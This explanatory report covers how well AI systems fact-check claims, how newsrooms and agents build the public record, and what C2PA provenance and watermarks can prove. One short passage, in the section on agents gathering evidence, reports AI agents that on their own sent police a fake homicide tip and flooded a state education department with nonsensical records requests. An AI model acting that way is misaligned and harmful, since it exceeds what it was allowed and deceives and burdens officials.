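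The average combines different accuracy rates for supported and unsupported claims. Used alone, two of the models inside GauntletScore each recognised about 89% of supported claims but caught only about 67% of unsupported ones. The typical local story in Maier's audit had 1.36 errors. If it also had 40 checkable claims, which is a guess, and an editor gave a model like this all the reporter's documents, the model would flag about five claims. Roughly one of those would be a real error, and the model would miss about one error in three.

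An editor could check five flags quickly, so the model would provide a useful second reading at a paper that has lost its copy desk. But it could catch only errors that the documents reveal. It would have passed the paving story because the reporter did not have the bank statement.

### Finding the evidence in a full folder

Checkers seldom receive exactly the right document. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) tested six leading models on 41 questions about an invented collection of financial documents. Each model answered every question three times with only the relevant files and three times with the whole collection.

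The questions also differed in how many linked look-ups they required. For example, to tell whether a fund may buy more of a stock, a model might have to find the version of the fund's rules that applied on a certain date, then the clause that limits holdings, then the fund's current value. The last three columns below cover the whole collection.

| Model | Accuracy, relevant files only | Accuracy, whole collection | Two look-ups | Five look-ups | Cost per correct answer |
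|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 (Zhipu) | 89.4% | 80.5% | 95.8% | 66.7% | $0.59 |
| GPT-5.6-sol (OpenAI) | 82.9% | 78.9% | 100% | 66.7% | $0.37 |
| Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 89.4% | 77.9% | 100% | 71.4% | $0.82 |
| Qwen3.8-Max (Alibaba) | 87.0% | 74.0% | 95.8% | 52.4% | $0.78 |
| Muse-Spark 1.2 (Meta) | 82.9% | 74.0% | 100% | 47.6% | $0.61 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro (Google) | 85.2% | 67.5% | 91.7% | 38.1% | $1.20 |

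All six models scored 4 to 18 points lower with the whole collection than with only the relevant files. But they mostly had trouble linking documents, and the number of look-ups a question required mattered more than the irrelevant files. With only the relevant files, every model answered all the two-step questions correctly, but the average on five-step questions was about 66%. Adding the irrelevant files lowered the five-step average to about 57%.

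Only seven questions needed five look-ups, so these averages are rough. Sánchez also audited the automatic grader and found that several of the study's conclusions depended on how the grader marked answers. The steep fall from two look-ups to five is probably real, since it appears in all six models, but the ranking of the models deserves little weight.

### Drawing a conclusion from medical research

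Deciding whether a treatment works takes evidence from more than one document. Cochrane, a research organisation, publishes systematic reviews in which experts gather the relevant studies, judge their quality and write a conclusion. In *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?*, Jung, Diniz and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the questions behind 268 recent reviews. The agents could search the web, but the researchers blocked access to the reviews themselves. Another AI model split each answer into individual facts and compared them with the review. In these comparisons, the model agreed with medical experts about as often as the experts agreed with each other.

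OpenAI's gpt-6.1-sol had the best result, an F1 of 0.411. F1 is the harmonic mean of recall and precision. Here, recall is the share of the facts in the experts' conclusion that the answer covers, and precision is the share of the answer's facts that the review supports, multiplied by one minus the share that the review contradicts. For example, if the review supports five of an answer's ten facts and contradicts two, the answer's precision is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40. If the answer also covers four of the experts' ten facts, its recall and F1 are both 0.40, about the level of the best model.

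The measure is somewhat harsh because a true statement counts against the answer if the review does not mention it. Contradictions are harder to excuse, and in the main test, between 45% and 84% of answers contained at least one claim that the review contradicted, depending on the system. That test used older models than gpt-6.1-sol. The researchers also read 20 agent logs. In 18 of them, the agent had drawn the wrong conclusion from its material, for instance by overstating very uncertain evidence or inventing the size of an effect. Only six showed errors in finding or choosing sources.

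Products that people already use also did poorly, even though the researchers did not block them from accessing the reviews. OpenEvidence, a tool for clinicians, scored 0.522, and the AI Overviews in Google's search results scored 0.384. More than half of each product's answers contradicted the review at least once.

### Whether the speaker changes the verdict

Reporters often take experts on trust, and an AI system could do the same or worse. In *From Leniency to Suspicion*, AlDahoul and Zaki (2026) tested whether models doubt a claim more when the person making it has a low-status job. They took claims that PolitiFact had rated and attached invented profiles that differed only in occupation, such as line cook or accountant. The prompts contained only the post and the profile, without any evidence.

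On 10 October 2026 they tested seven commercial models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on 800 of these claims. None rated claims as less credible when they came from lower-status posters. Claude Haiku 4.5 was slightly more lenient towards those posters, by 0.62 points on a 100-point scale. Among open models, AlDahoul and Zaki found that one widely reused training recipe, Tülu-3, did produce a bias against lower-status posters, but the effect was under one percentage point.

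The poster's track record had a larger effect. All seven commercial models were more likely to judge a claim false when the profile mentioned two earlier posts that fact-checkers had rated false. For the six models that gave ratings, the increase was between 1.3 and 7.0 points. This is reasonable up to a point, and an editor would do the same, but it becomes a problem when an unreliable person's claim is true. AlDahoul and Zaki also review earlier studies in which a speaker's nationality, gender or party changed models' judgements of identical statements, so their result on occupation does not show that AI checkers are unbiased in general.

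### How AI assistants relay the news

Many people ask chatbots what has happened without ever asking for a fact-check. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) reports that 10% of respondents in the Reuters Institute's 2026 survey used AI chatbots for news. It also summarizes an audit, published by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC in October 2025, that found significant problems in 45% of AI assistants' answers and sourcing problems in 31%. The 45% figure is not a factual error rate, because it includes problems other than false statements.

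Newer tests have focused on known falsehoods. When tested on ten false claims in the news in January 2026, 11 chatbots repeated them more than 28% of the time, according to NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026). NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, then worked with the American broadcaster NPR on a test of falsehoods spread by China, Iran and Russia. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reported in August that popular chatbots debunked most of these and did better than search engines. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse. The two tests used different claims, so the better result in August may not mean the chatbots had improved.

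New claims are harder for AI systems to check. In August 2026 Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, reported 39 major errors from the first five months of a trial. Most of the models it tested misidentified an AI-generated image of a cabin window on a Ryanair flight as real. Some chatbots gave the right answer days later, often citing Full Fact's articles, while others kept repeating the mistake.

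Grok also made mistakes when checking wartime images. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) described its inconsistent answers about images from the fighting in June 2025. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) reported that Grok again missed some manipulated images during the war that began in February 2026. Grok's accurate replies cited professional fact-checkers.

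An answer can also mislead even when every fact in it is right. Jordaan (2026), in *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure*, describes chatbots that got the facts right but failed on context and judgement, and so gave some legitimacy to conspiracy theories. Peter Canby's checkers at the New Yorker had the same difficulty with "fact-based opinions". Scores for individual claims do not capture this problem.

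### Why the scores are so far apart

Some of the spread comes from how researchers treat unclear cases. Renault and colleagues found that Grok and Perplexity agreed on 52.6% of the posts both had rated, but gave opposite verdicts on only 13.6%. Wack and Warren had a Perplexity model check a sample of Grok's cases and excluded the claims that the Perplexity model could not resolve. On the rest, it agreed with 84.2% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 79.8% of its "false" verdicts. The two studies used different posts and models, but excluding unclear cases probably explains much of the gap.

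AI systems also do much better when somebody has already worked out the answer. OpenAI's o3-deep-research scored 0.508 on the health questions when it could find the Cochrane reviews and 0.337 when it could not. Caulfield's agent had similar help from old fact-checks, and the chatbots that debunked well-known propaganda probably did too. This help is not available for new material, such as an image from an air strike that morning.

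The human labels used to score these systems may be unreliable. On LLM-AggreFact, the leading systems all score about 60% on one dataset, ExpertQA, and about 90% on another, REVEAL, though the task is the same. ExpertQA's claims may be unusually hard, or its labels may be unreliable.

Someone who asks an AI system to check a claim often can't tell whether the claim is easy or hard to check, and the system's stated confidence is little help. Sánchez reports that models' stated confidence was the same whether they were right or wrong. Agreement between models from different companies seems to be a better guide. When two of GauntletScore's models both rated a claim as supported with high confidence, they were right 98.7% of the time, but this happened with only a fifth of the claims.

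## Checking a claim against the record versus producing the record

An AI fact-checker compares a claim with the record, meaning the documents, reporting, data and earlier fact-checks it can access. Reporters help produce that record when they interview a witness, sit through a meeting, get an office to release a document, or persuade a reluctant source to talk by promising confidentiality.

Checking differs from producing the record in that other people could already get the evidence before the checker did anything. In the invented paving story, comparing the woman's spreadsheet with the county's published budget would be checking. Getting the treasurer to hand over the bank statement would be producing the record, because until then only the county and its bank could read it.

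Professional fact-checkers both check claims against the record and help produce it. They look up official figures, and they also phone the person who made the claim to ask what it was based on. In *Community Notes*, a study of X's user-written notes in different languages, Stewart, Greenwold and Marselo (2025) count these calls among the advantages professionals have over volunteers, who often lack the standing to get a reply.

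### Three claims

Suppose a senator says that unemployment in a state doubled last year, but the official rate rose only from 3% to 4%. An AI system can find the figures, compare them and link to the table. That is enough to check the claim because a statistics office has already surveyed thousands of households at public expense. On claims like this, a good AI checker should do at least as well as a reporter on deadline.

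Suppose someone posts a photo of a flooded street and says it was taken last night. If a newspaper ran the same photo in 2017, a reverse image search, which looks for earlier copies of a picture, will refute the claim in seconds. But if the photo had stayed on somebody's phone since 2017, the search will find nothing, just as it would for a photo taken last night. Someone then has to question the person who posted it or ask a resident whether the street flooded.

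The hardest case is an allegation about a town council that no reporter covers. Suppose a resident writes on Facebook that three council members agreed over dinner to sell a park to the mayor's cousin. An AI system might find the agenda, the minutes of the vote, the deed and a company registration that links the buyer to the cousin. That would be useful, and more than most residents would manage, but none of these documents covers the dinner. Minutes describe official meetings, so the fact that they don't mention a private one is no evidence that it didn't happen. Until somebody talks to the people said to have been there, the right verdict on the dinner is "not enough information".

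### The PolitiFact experiment

*Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek could match PolitiFact's six labels. The experiment is a good test of how much AI checkers gain when the record already contains the answer. It used claims that PolitiFact had checked between 2007 and October 2024, and the results below cover 6,137 claims.

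In the basic version, a model received only the claim and the name of whoever had made it. It then chose one of six labels, from "True" to "Pants on fire" (false and ridiculous), or answered "Not enough information". The researchers scored the answers by macro F1, the plain average of the F1 scores for each of the six labels, so that a model could not do well by favouring the most common label. A program that always answered "False" would be right 31% of the time, but its macro F1 would be only 0.08.

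In the other version, the models also received summaries of PolitiFact's own articles. The researchers had GPT-3.5 summarise some 24,000 of them, and for each claim a search tool picked out the three, six or nine summaries closest to it in meaning. These are the macro F1 scores for some of the models:

| Model | Without summaries | With six summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B (Meta) | 0.14 | 0.38 |
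| Llama 3.2 90B (Meta) | 0.20 | 0.84 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.25 | 0.89 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash (Google) | 0.32 | 0.88 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash with web search | 0.27 | 0.87 |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 0.26 | 0.90 |
| GPT-4o with web search | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| o1, a reasoning model (OpenAI) | 0.38 | 0.91 |

The nine standard models, which had no web search or reasoning mode, scored between 0.14 and 0.32 from memory. GPT-4o was right 27% of the time, less often than the program that always answers "False". Reasoning models did only slightly better.

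DeVerna and colleagues describe the gains from web search as moderate, but that is an average of very different results. Search nearly tripled GPT-4o's score, while both Gemini models that the researchers tested with search did slightly worse with it and almost never linked to a source. GPT-4o's improvement is also less impressive than it looks, because search often led it to the verdict it was graded against. In 46% of its answers, it linked to PolitiFact's article about the claim it was checking.

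With the summaries, most models scored between 0.80 and 0.92. But each summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict in brackets, and for 98% of the claims, the six summaries provided included the one about that claim. A model could therefore score very well by recognising the right summary and copying its label. Because copying a label takes no reasoning about evidence, the experiment can't establish DeVerna and colleagues' conclusion that the models are limited mainly by access to the right information rather than by their reasoning. Deleting the labels would not have fixed this, since the researchers had asked for summaries that focused on each article's main conclusion. A fairer test would supply the statistics and transcripts PolitiFact worked from and leave out everything PolitiFact wrote.

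The models made mistakes even when they were given the verdicts. GPT-4o was right 86% of the time with six summaries, though copying the verdicts perfectly would have given about 98%. The best system, GPT-4o with both web search and summaries, identified only 64% of the "Pants on fire" claims and probably marked most of the rest "False".

So the experiment shows that models can find and use human fact-checks, but not that they can replace the people who write them. Finding old fact-checks is still useful, because politicians repeat themselves, and a system that recognises a familiar claim saves someone from checking it again. The models were much worse at recognising when they lacked an answer, and often gave a verdict even when the search tool failed to supply the matching summary. A model that does this would be a poor judge of the allegation about the council dinner.

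### Newer models and hidden answers

The models in this experiment date from 2024 and early 2025, and today's would probably score higher. The most similar later tests are not replications, because they changed the claims as well as the models. Several of them do address the problem of models being able to see the answer. In the health study described earlier, OpenAI's newer o3-deep-research also did much worse without access to the expert reviews.

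Another solution is to limit the search by date. *ClaimCheck* (2025) tests a fact-checking system built on small models and lets it search only for pages older than the claim, so it cannot find the professional fact-check or any later reporting.

Lu and Setiawan (2026), in *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers*, measured how much difference such a limit makes. They removed evidence from fact-checking sites and had Qwen3-14B, a mid-sized open model, sort claims into true and false. The model got 84.4% right with all the remaining evidence and 78.2% with only pages shown to predate the claim. About half of this gap came from hindsight. The rest arose because the filter also removed many pages that had no reliable date, which left some claims with little or no evidence. On a second set of claims, where only 4% of the evidence was newer than the claim, the filter made almost no difference.

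A model scored 78% without any fact-checks. That is not high, since about two-thirds of the claims were false, and some of the outcomes may have been in the model's training data. Still, the score suggests that models can do some checking of their own rather than only repeat what human fact-checkers have written.

Lu and Setiawan also give an example of a verdict changing with the record. In April 2020 Facebook treated the claim that COVID-19 was manufactured in a laboratory as false and removed posts that made it. In May 2021 it allowed such posts again, because the idea that the virus came from a laboratory had begun to get serious attention. An AI checker in April 2020 would have had the same record as Facebook's moderators, and better reasoning could not have supplied the missing information.

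Accuracy also depends heavily on finding the right evidence. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026) reports that models' accuracy rose by 14 to 22 percentage points when they received the correct evidence instead of the results of their own searches. Engineers can work on improving search, but better search doesn't help when the evidence was never in the record.

### Community Notes and professional fact-checkers

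Volunteers occasionally draw on professional fact-checks too. Stewart and colleagues examined 671,358 Community Notes from September 2024 to June 2025 and found that 3.2% linked to a fact-checking organisation certified by the International Fact-Checking Network. Users rated 12.7% of these notes helpful enough for X to publish, compared with 8.1% of the others. The links may not explain the difference, since professional fact-checkers may choose claims that are easier to settle.

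Stewart and colleagues call volunteers' overall reliance on fact-checks "minimal". Their count of links probably understates it, because a volunteer might read a fact-check and then link only to the government report it cites. The count also leaves out ordinary news articles, which are part of the same record.

The risk is greatest in small languages. The certified organisations publish mainly in 48 languages, and 24 of these have only one organisation. In Norwegian, 6.7% of notes linked to a certified fact-checker, and three-quarters of those used the only Norwegian one. If that organisation closed, about one Norwegian note in 20 would lose a source of this kind. Some volunteers could switch to foreign fact-checkers. Of the non-English notes that cited a fact-checker, 30.6% already linked to at least one that publishes mainly in a language other than the note's. A Spanish organisation may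 well have checked a fake video that spread worldwide, but it is unlikely to have checked a rumour about a Norwegian municipality.

The effect also varies by language. Japanese notes that cited a fact-checker were more than twice as likely to be rated helpful as Japanese notes in general, while Italian notes that cited one were slightly less likely to be rated helpful than Italian notes in general. No Danish note cited a certified organisation, although Denmark has one. In some languages, losing the only fact-checker would therefore change Community Notes very little.

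Meta's switch to user-written notes in the United States shows how a platform can keep using fact-checkers' work after it stops funding them. Note writers can still link to the fact-checkers' articles, and notes with such links do better on X, but the fact-checkers aren't paid for the links.

### Do AI checkers defund the people they rely on?

AI could weaken the record that AI checkers need, much of which newsrooms and fact-checking organisations produce. People who get their answer from an AI system have less reason to visit the publisher whose reporting went into it. The publisher loses advertising and subscription revenue, and payments from AI companies for its articles do not make up the loss. It therefore cuts reporting, and AI checkers have less to check new claims against.

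The evidence above supports the claim that AI checkers need the record, but newsrooms produce only part of it. When GPT-4o searched the web for PolitiFact's claims, it cited fact-checking sites most often, then news outlets, then government websites. Taxpayers fund statistics offices and courts, so an AI system could still correct the senator's unemployment figure if every newspaper in the state closed, though the council allegation would be much harder to check.

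Publishers are losing visitors, but how much of the loss is due to AI is less clear. Medill found that traffic to local newspapers' websites had halved. Nieman Lab's Mark Keierleber reports that McClatchy's executives told staff its papers had lost 39% of their unique visitors and 17% of their paid digital subscribers in a year. Particle News' *medill report 136 local papers closed as independent owners struggle* says Medill's researchers linked an earlier drop, about 45% in four years at the top 100 newspaper sites, partly to generative AI in search and partly to platforms giving local news less prominence. The traffic figures also cover every kind of visit. A newspaper can lose a visit when someone asks a chatbot to check a claim or when someone asks it for last night's football score, and probably many more people ask for the score.

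It is also uncertain whether AI caused the cuts in reporting. McClatchy laid off more than 90 journalists in September 2026, and a person close to the decision told the New York Times that the reason was "business performance in some areas," not AI. AI may still have contributed indirectly, since losing two-fifths of your visitors hurts business performance. But advertisers had been leaving newspapers for many years before chatbots existed, so "help to defund" is a fair description, while "defund" would overstate AI's role.

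Payment is the hardest question to settle. White (2026), in *Inside the Rise of “AI-Native” Newsrooms Run by Autonomous Agents*, an October roundup of media news, reports mixed developments. Google has expanded a news AI pilot to more than 400 publications, including local American ones. The chief executive of Reach, a British newspaper group, has promoted its AI deal with Google as a template while pressing OpenAI over scraping, the automated copying of web pages. Legal experts say that Meta's new commercial terms will allow it to scrape news sites. Some publishers can evidently bargain, but we can't tell from the number of publications how much any of them earns.

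Publishers also need not spend licensing money on reporters. McClatchy's survival plan includes four new lifestyle websites with AI-generated articles, and its executives said little about local news when they presented the plan. A county that has lost its only newspaper has no new reporting to license. AI companies as a group would benefit from a better record, but each would do best if its competitors paid for it, so even companies that see the problem may do little about it.

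### Agents that gather evidence

The best reply to this argument is that AI systems can produce a record themselves. An AI agent can file a records request, read public data, transcribe a meeting and write to the people involved. Newsrooms already use agents for parts of this work. If the work costs a few dollars, a town that could never afford a reporter might still get some coverage.

In July 2026 the New York Times launched News Agent, an internal tool that drafts Freedom of Information Act requests and searches large collections of documents. In *New York Times folds newsroom AI agents into one tool*, Abu-Fadel (2026) describes how the Times used an earlier version on about 3 million pages that the Justice Department had released on Jeffrey Epstein. By the Times's own count, more than 100 journalists asked it about 4,500 questions between February and mid-June, and it contributed to at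 least 20 stories. It could also find pages that the government had released twice with different redactions, so reporters could read text in one copy that was blacked out in the other. That comes close to producing evidence, because hardly anyone would find such pairs by hand. But many of the tool's leads failed when reporters checked them against the original documents.

Other outlets let agents do most of the work. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *AI-native newsrooms run by autonomous agents are already publishing news*, summarises a Reuters Institute feature on several of them and mentions a database that lists about 30 worldwide:

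- Tucson Daily Brief, in Arizona, has a "live AI reporter" that drafts coverage of town halls. The founder edits and fact-checks every draft and says they are about 90% ready to publish. The site is not yet profitable.
- Moj Kraj, in Croatia, covers more than 124 localities from over 2,000 sources. Its system writes about 100 drafts a day, of which 20 to 30 score high enough to publish.
- RuntimeWire, in the United States, published a story about six minutes after its founder fed in the transcript of a conference talk, hours before the magazine WIRED. Nobody from RuntimeWire had attended.
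- Redazione Zero, in Italy, lets agents choose and write stories without a person reading them first. Its rules exclude crime and court reporting and limit health coverage.

Tucson's town hall drafts are the best evidence for the reply, since an agent that covers public meetings adds to the record where nobody else may be taking notes. RuntimeWire was fast, but it worked from an existing transcript. Moj Kraj's sources may include useful town notices that few people would otherwise read, but gathering notices is different from questioning the officials who wrote them. The Reuters Institute did not audit the accuracy of any of these outlets.

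Someone also has to answer records requests. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports AI Is Flooding Public Records Offices With Requests* (2026) describes companies that collect government records and turn them into sales leads. Two of them each send about 180,000 requests a year, and a third claims to send about 10,000 a day. If that is true year-round, it alone sends about twice the record 1.7 million requests that federal agencies received last year. In Panton, Vermont, a town of 660 people, the clerk who handles records requests also handles the budget, vendor payments and tax disputes. Some states have responded by making requests easier to deny, which will also affect reporters and residents.

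Agents have also contacted officials in ways that would be unacceptable from a reporter. According to WHRO's *Anthropic AI agents submitted records requests to Virginia’s education department* (2026), the department said it had received an "influx in nonsensical or incomplete" communications over several months, including through its records portal. Political Wire's *AI Agents Tried to Fill Out Visa Forms* (2026) quotes a New York Times report that Anthropic's agents, acting on their own, sent Philadelphia's police a fake homicide tip. These were not journalism projects, so they provide little evidence of what a carefully supervised agent would do. But they give officials a reason to ignore messages from agents, which would limit how much reporting agents could do.

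None of the agents in Abu-Fadel's two accounts interviews a witness or protects a confidential source. An agent could email the three council members about the dinner, and they might all deny it. A waiter who overheard them would want the same assurance as the woman with the spreadsheet, and he might worry that a court could order the company behind the agent to hand over the conversation. A court can pressure a reporter too, but reporters have gone to jail rather than name a source.

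## What a signed record of origin proves about an image, video or text

A reverse image search can't date the photo of the flooded street if nobody has published it before. A record made inside the camera could establish the date, because it is attached to the file and doesn't depend on anyone having archived the picture. C2PA, an industry body whose steering committee includes Adobe, the BBC, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, writes the main standard for such provenance records, which it calls Content Credentials. A photo with an accurate history can still have a false caption, so an editor would need to check the caption even if the record were perfect.

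### Hashes, signatures and certificates

A hash is a short string of characters that a program computes from a file. The same file always gives the same hash. Changing one pixel changes the hash completely, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash, so comparing hashes shows whether two files are identical.

A hash alone doesn't stop cheating, because anyone who alters a photo can compute a new hash for it. A digital signature does more. The signer has two linked numbers, a private key that stays secret and a public key that anyone may have. With H standing for the hash function, signing and checking work like this:

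1. The signer computes h = H(file).
2. The signer computes a signature, s = Sign(private key, h).
3. The checker computes H(file received) and runs Verify(public key, H(file received), s). The answer is "true" only if the file still gives the hash h and the matching private key produced s.

Someone with only the public key can check signatures but can't make them.

A public key is a number, so the checker also needs to know whose it is. A company called a certificate authority signs a certificate stating that a given public key belongs to a given product or organisation. The checker accepts the certificate if its issuer is on the trust list. If a private key leaks, the authority can revoke the certificate, but this works only if checkers look for revocations.

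### One photo from camera to reader

Suppose a press photographer takes a picture of a flooded street with a camera that supports C2PA. The camera records statements about the image, such as that a camera captured it and at what time. It adds a hash of the image, signs the whole record and attaches it to the file. C2PA calls this signed record a manifest. An outside timestamp service can also sign a statement that the signature existed at a given time.

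A picture editor then crops and brightens the photo, which changes the pixels, so the camera's hash no longer matches. If the editing program supports C2PA, it adds a new manifest that lists the crop and the brightening, contains a hash of the edited image, and keeps the camera's manifest as part of the history. The program signs the new manifest with its own key. A reader of the published version therefore relies on the program to have recorded the edits properly. *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft study (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), recommends that checking tools show where the edits are and, if possible, a thumbnail of the original.

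The newspaper then publishes the photo and adds its name. Under C2PA's current rules, only hardware and software products sign manifests, so the newspaper signs a separate statement of identity with a second certificate. IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news industry, advises publishers for now to delete all the earlier records and attach a new one containing only what they are willing to vouch for. This is for safety, because an earlier record may show exactly where and when a photographer was standing, and many tools can't yet remove such details selectively. But the photo then reaches readers without the camera's signature, so they have to rely on the newspaper's account of its history.

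Finally, a reader uploads the photo to a checking tool, or validator, which recomputes the hash, checks the signature and looks for the issuer on the trust list. C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026) lists the possible results. "Valid" means that the record and the file are intact, but the signer may not be on the trust list. "Trusted" means that the signer is also on the list. The tool may also find no credentials, as is still the case with most files. "Trusted" describes only the signer's certificate, though a reader could easily take it as a judgement of the photo.

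### How watermarks differ

Content Credentials are stored alongside the picture in the file, so they disappear if someone takes a screenshot or a website strips the extra data. C2PA does not protect against complete removal. A watermark is instead part of the picture, made of tiny changes to the pixels that people can't see but a matching detector can read. The fake Bieber picture contained one such watermark, Google's SynthID.

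In *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking*, Nemecek, He and colleagues (2026) used Pixel Seal, a watermark from Meta that hides 256 bits in each image. The detector reads 256 bits from any image and counts how many match the expected pattern. They counted a watermark as present if at least 192 bits (75%) matched. If the bits behave like coin tosses, unmarked images should average 128 matches, with a standard deviation of √(256 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 8. The threshold is then eight standard deviations above the average, so false alarms should be extremely rare. In the test, unmarked images matched 50.2% of the bits on average and marked ones 99.9%. After a simulated screenshot, the lowest-scoring marked image still matched 90.6%.

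A hash would have failed on every one of those screenshots. But a watermark holds very little information, and its detector gives a statistical answer. Skilled attackers can remove watermarks or add them to pictures where they don't belong. IPTC says that anyone who knows a watermark's algorithm can easily reverse-engineer it, so companies keep the details secret and outsiders must rely on the company's detector. Google opened its SynthID Detector to general use in October 2026, according to ケータイ Watch's *グーグル、AIコンテンツ識別ツール「SynthID Detector」一般提供* (2026). Young and colleagues had warned that public detectors need extra safeguards, such as multiple watermarks, because attackers can learn from the detectors' answers.

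Because the two methods fail in different circumstances, some companies combine them. The watermark can carry an ID number that leads to a stored copy of the manifest. If a social network strips the manifest, a checker reads the number, fetches the copy and compares the hashes. Google's Gemini adds both Content Credentials and SynthID to the images it makes, and OpenAI has announced it will do the same.

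Young and colleagues examined 60 combinations of results from credentials, watermarks and fingerprints (approximate hashes that still match after small edits). Only 20 justified high confidence. In all 20, the file had either an intact credential or a watermark that led to a stored one, and the file's exact hash matched the one in the credential. That match provides the certainty. If someone has resized a photo, the watermark may still lead to the right record, but it can't show that resizing was the only change.

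### Four claims and four test cases

A reader might take a credential to support any of these claims:

- The file is unchanged since signing.
- A particular key signed it.
- The stated history is accurate.
- What the file depicts is true.

The cryptography supports the claims about the file and the key, apart from some gaps in C2PA's rules described below. It doesn't show that the stated history is accurate or that the depicted event happened. A signature protects a statement from later changes whether or not the statement is true. Young and colleagues note that a valid manifest can contain arbitrary statements, so a reader has to decide whether to trust the signer.

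The difference matters in the following cases, where the screen is showing an AI-generated picture:

| Case | Unchanged since signing | Signed with that key | Stated history accurate | Depiction true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staged scene | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Genuine photo with a false caption | Yes | Yes | Yes | The photo is, the caption isn't |
| Photograph of a screen | Yes | Yes | Literally, but it misleads | No |
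| File signed with a stolen key | Yes | Yes, but not by the key's owner | Unknown | Unknown |

Suppose a photographer pays two men to act as looters in the flooded street. The camera correctly records the time and the exposure, and the photo passes every check. Someone would have to ask the men, or a shopkeeper who watched, to learn that the looting was staged.

A credential covers a caption only if the caption is inside the signed record. If somebody posts the genuine flood photo and names the wrong town, those words are outside the record, although a date or location in it could still contradict them. If a newspaper puts a false caption inside the record, the signature proves that the newspaper wrote it, so a misled reader knows whom to complain to.

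A photograph of a screen is harder to deal with, because "captured by a camera" is true even though the scene was a monitor. Better cryptography can't fix this, since nobody has altered any data.

If a signing key is stolen, a signature still shows which key was used but no longer reliably shows that the key's owner signed the file. The thief can write any history for a file and sign it. Readers are protected only if somebody notices the theft, the certificate authority revokes the certificate and the reader's tool checks for revocation.

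### Signing inside the camera sensor

The accuracy of the stated history depends on how hard it is to tamper with the device that writes it. Young and colleagues found that conventional offline cameras can't support high-confidence results and that trustworthy records need secure hardware inside the device. On an ordinary computer, the owner can usually change any program, including the one that writes the manifest.

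In September 2026, Apple announced a camera sensor for its iPhone 18 Pro models that can "sign every pixel it sees" (Apple, 2026). Apple calls the feature Reference Image. *Will Apple's 'Reference Image' Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?* (Gregory, 2026) explains how it works. Each sensor creates its own private key in the factory and never releases it. When the user chooses Reference mode, the sensor signs the raw data and an earliest possible capture time before any other part of the phone can process the data. The phone's security chip signs details such as zoom and exposure, and the phone soon adds a latest possible capture time. The result is a sort of digital negative. If the owner later wants to publish a Reference Image, Apple's servers check the signatures, turn the raw data into a viewable picture and sign that picture.

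This would be very useful for the flooded street, because a negative with an earliest capture time of yesterday evening can't have been captured in 2017. But someone could have made it by photographing a 2017 photo on a monitor. Apple runs an AI model on the raw data to look for signs that it didn't come from a genuine Apple sensor, but a photograph of a screen would come from a genuine sensor. Gregory reports that Apple's technical paper doesn't specify whether the model also looks for photographs of screens.

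Gregory works for the human rights group WITNESS, which has campaigned for such cameras for more than a decade, and Apple briefed him before the launch. He praised the engineering design, but independent attacks on the phones are needed to show how well it works in practice.

### The April 2026 security study

In April, Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* that C2PA's specifications and the products built on them don't meet their claimed security goals. Most of these security researchers are at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County. One works for the US National Security Agency, and Neal Krawetz, who runs the forensics site Hacker Factor, has criticised C2PA since at least 2024.

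They identified two goals that C2PA claims for itself. A validator should detect tampering with the credentials, and it should detect changes to the file outside certain exempt parts. They added three goals that they think any such system needs:

- The device that signs and the validator should agree on the time of signing.
- Validators that follow the same version and trust lists should reach the same result.
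- A validator should detect a change to any part of the file.

The full study covered version 2.2 of the specifications. In their summary, the researchers extend the findings to version 2.4, which C2PA released the same month. They list several causes of failure.

C2PA doesn't require validators to check whether an authority has revoked a certificate. This defeats all five goals, because a validator may accept anything signed with a key that is publicly known to be compromised. In one case, a user showed that a Nikon Z6 III camera could be made to sign an AI-generated image, and Nikon revoked the certificate in November 2025. More than six months later, one of Adobe's tools still reported the signature as valid, while another tool reported it as invalid, and neither showed that the certificate had been revoked.

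C2PA made checking whether a certificate has been revoked optional for privacy reasons. The only method it allows is to query a server about a particular certificate, which shows the server's operator that somebody is interested in it. The researchers recommend that validators download whole lists of revoked certificates instead, which would reveal much less, but C2PA's rules forbid this.

**Times and places.** The main signature doesn't cover the timestamp, so a validator can display a replaced date without any warning. Some parts of a file are also exempt from the signature, which lets people remove private details after signing but also lets someone alter them. Google's Pixel 10 Pro phone stores a photo's location in an exempt part, and a validator displayed a false location that researchers had put there. A wrong time or place can make a news photo as misleading as an altered image.

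Signed records can expire. An image from a pilot project by Arizona's Secretary of State passed the checks in January 2025 but failed them a year later, partly because of expired certificates, although the file hadn't changed. A newspaper archive needs records that stay valid for decades.

C2PA runs a conformance programme that certifies products, but the researchers found that it relied largely on what companies reported about themselves and that no one examined the products' source code.

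The researchers say the underlying cryptography is well tested and blame the result on how C2PA uses it. If the signer's key is safe, the hash still exposes changes to the pixels. The study shows that the guarantee fails under attack, which is when a newsroom would need it most, but it doesn't measure how many credentials in circulation are false. The researchers advise against relying on C2PA yet for journalism or legal evidence.

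C2PA adopted some of the study's suggestions in version 2.3, released in January 2026, and the Pixel 10 Pro also includes some. Version 2.4 addresses none of the remaining concerns, and C2PA doesn't appear to have published a direct reply. Its deployment guidance, released in July, doesn't mention the study and describes the conformance programme quite differently, as an independent signal that a product "correctly implements the standard". By 14 May, 54 products from 31 companies had passed.

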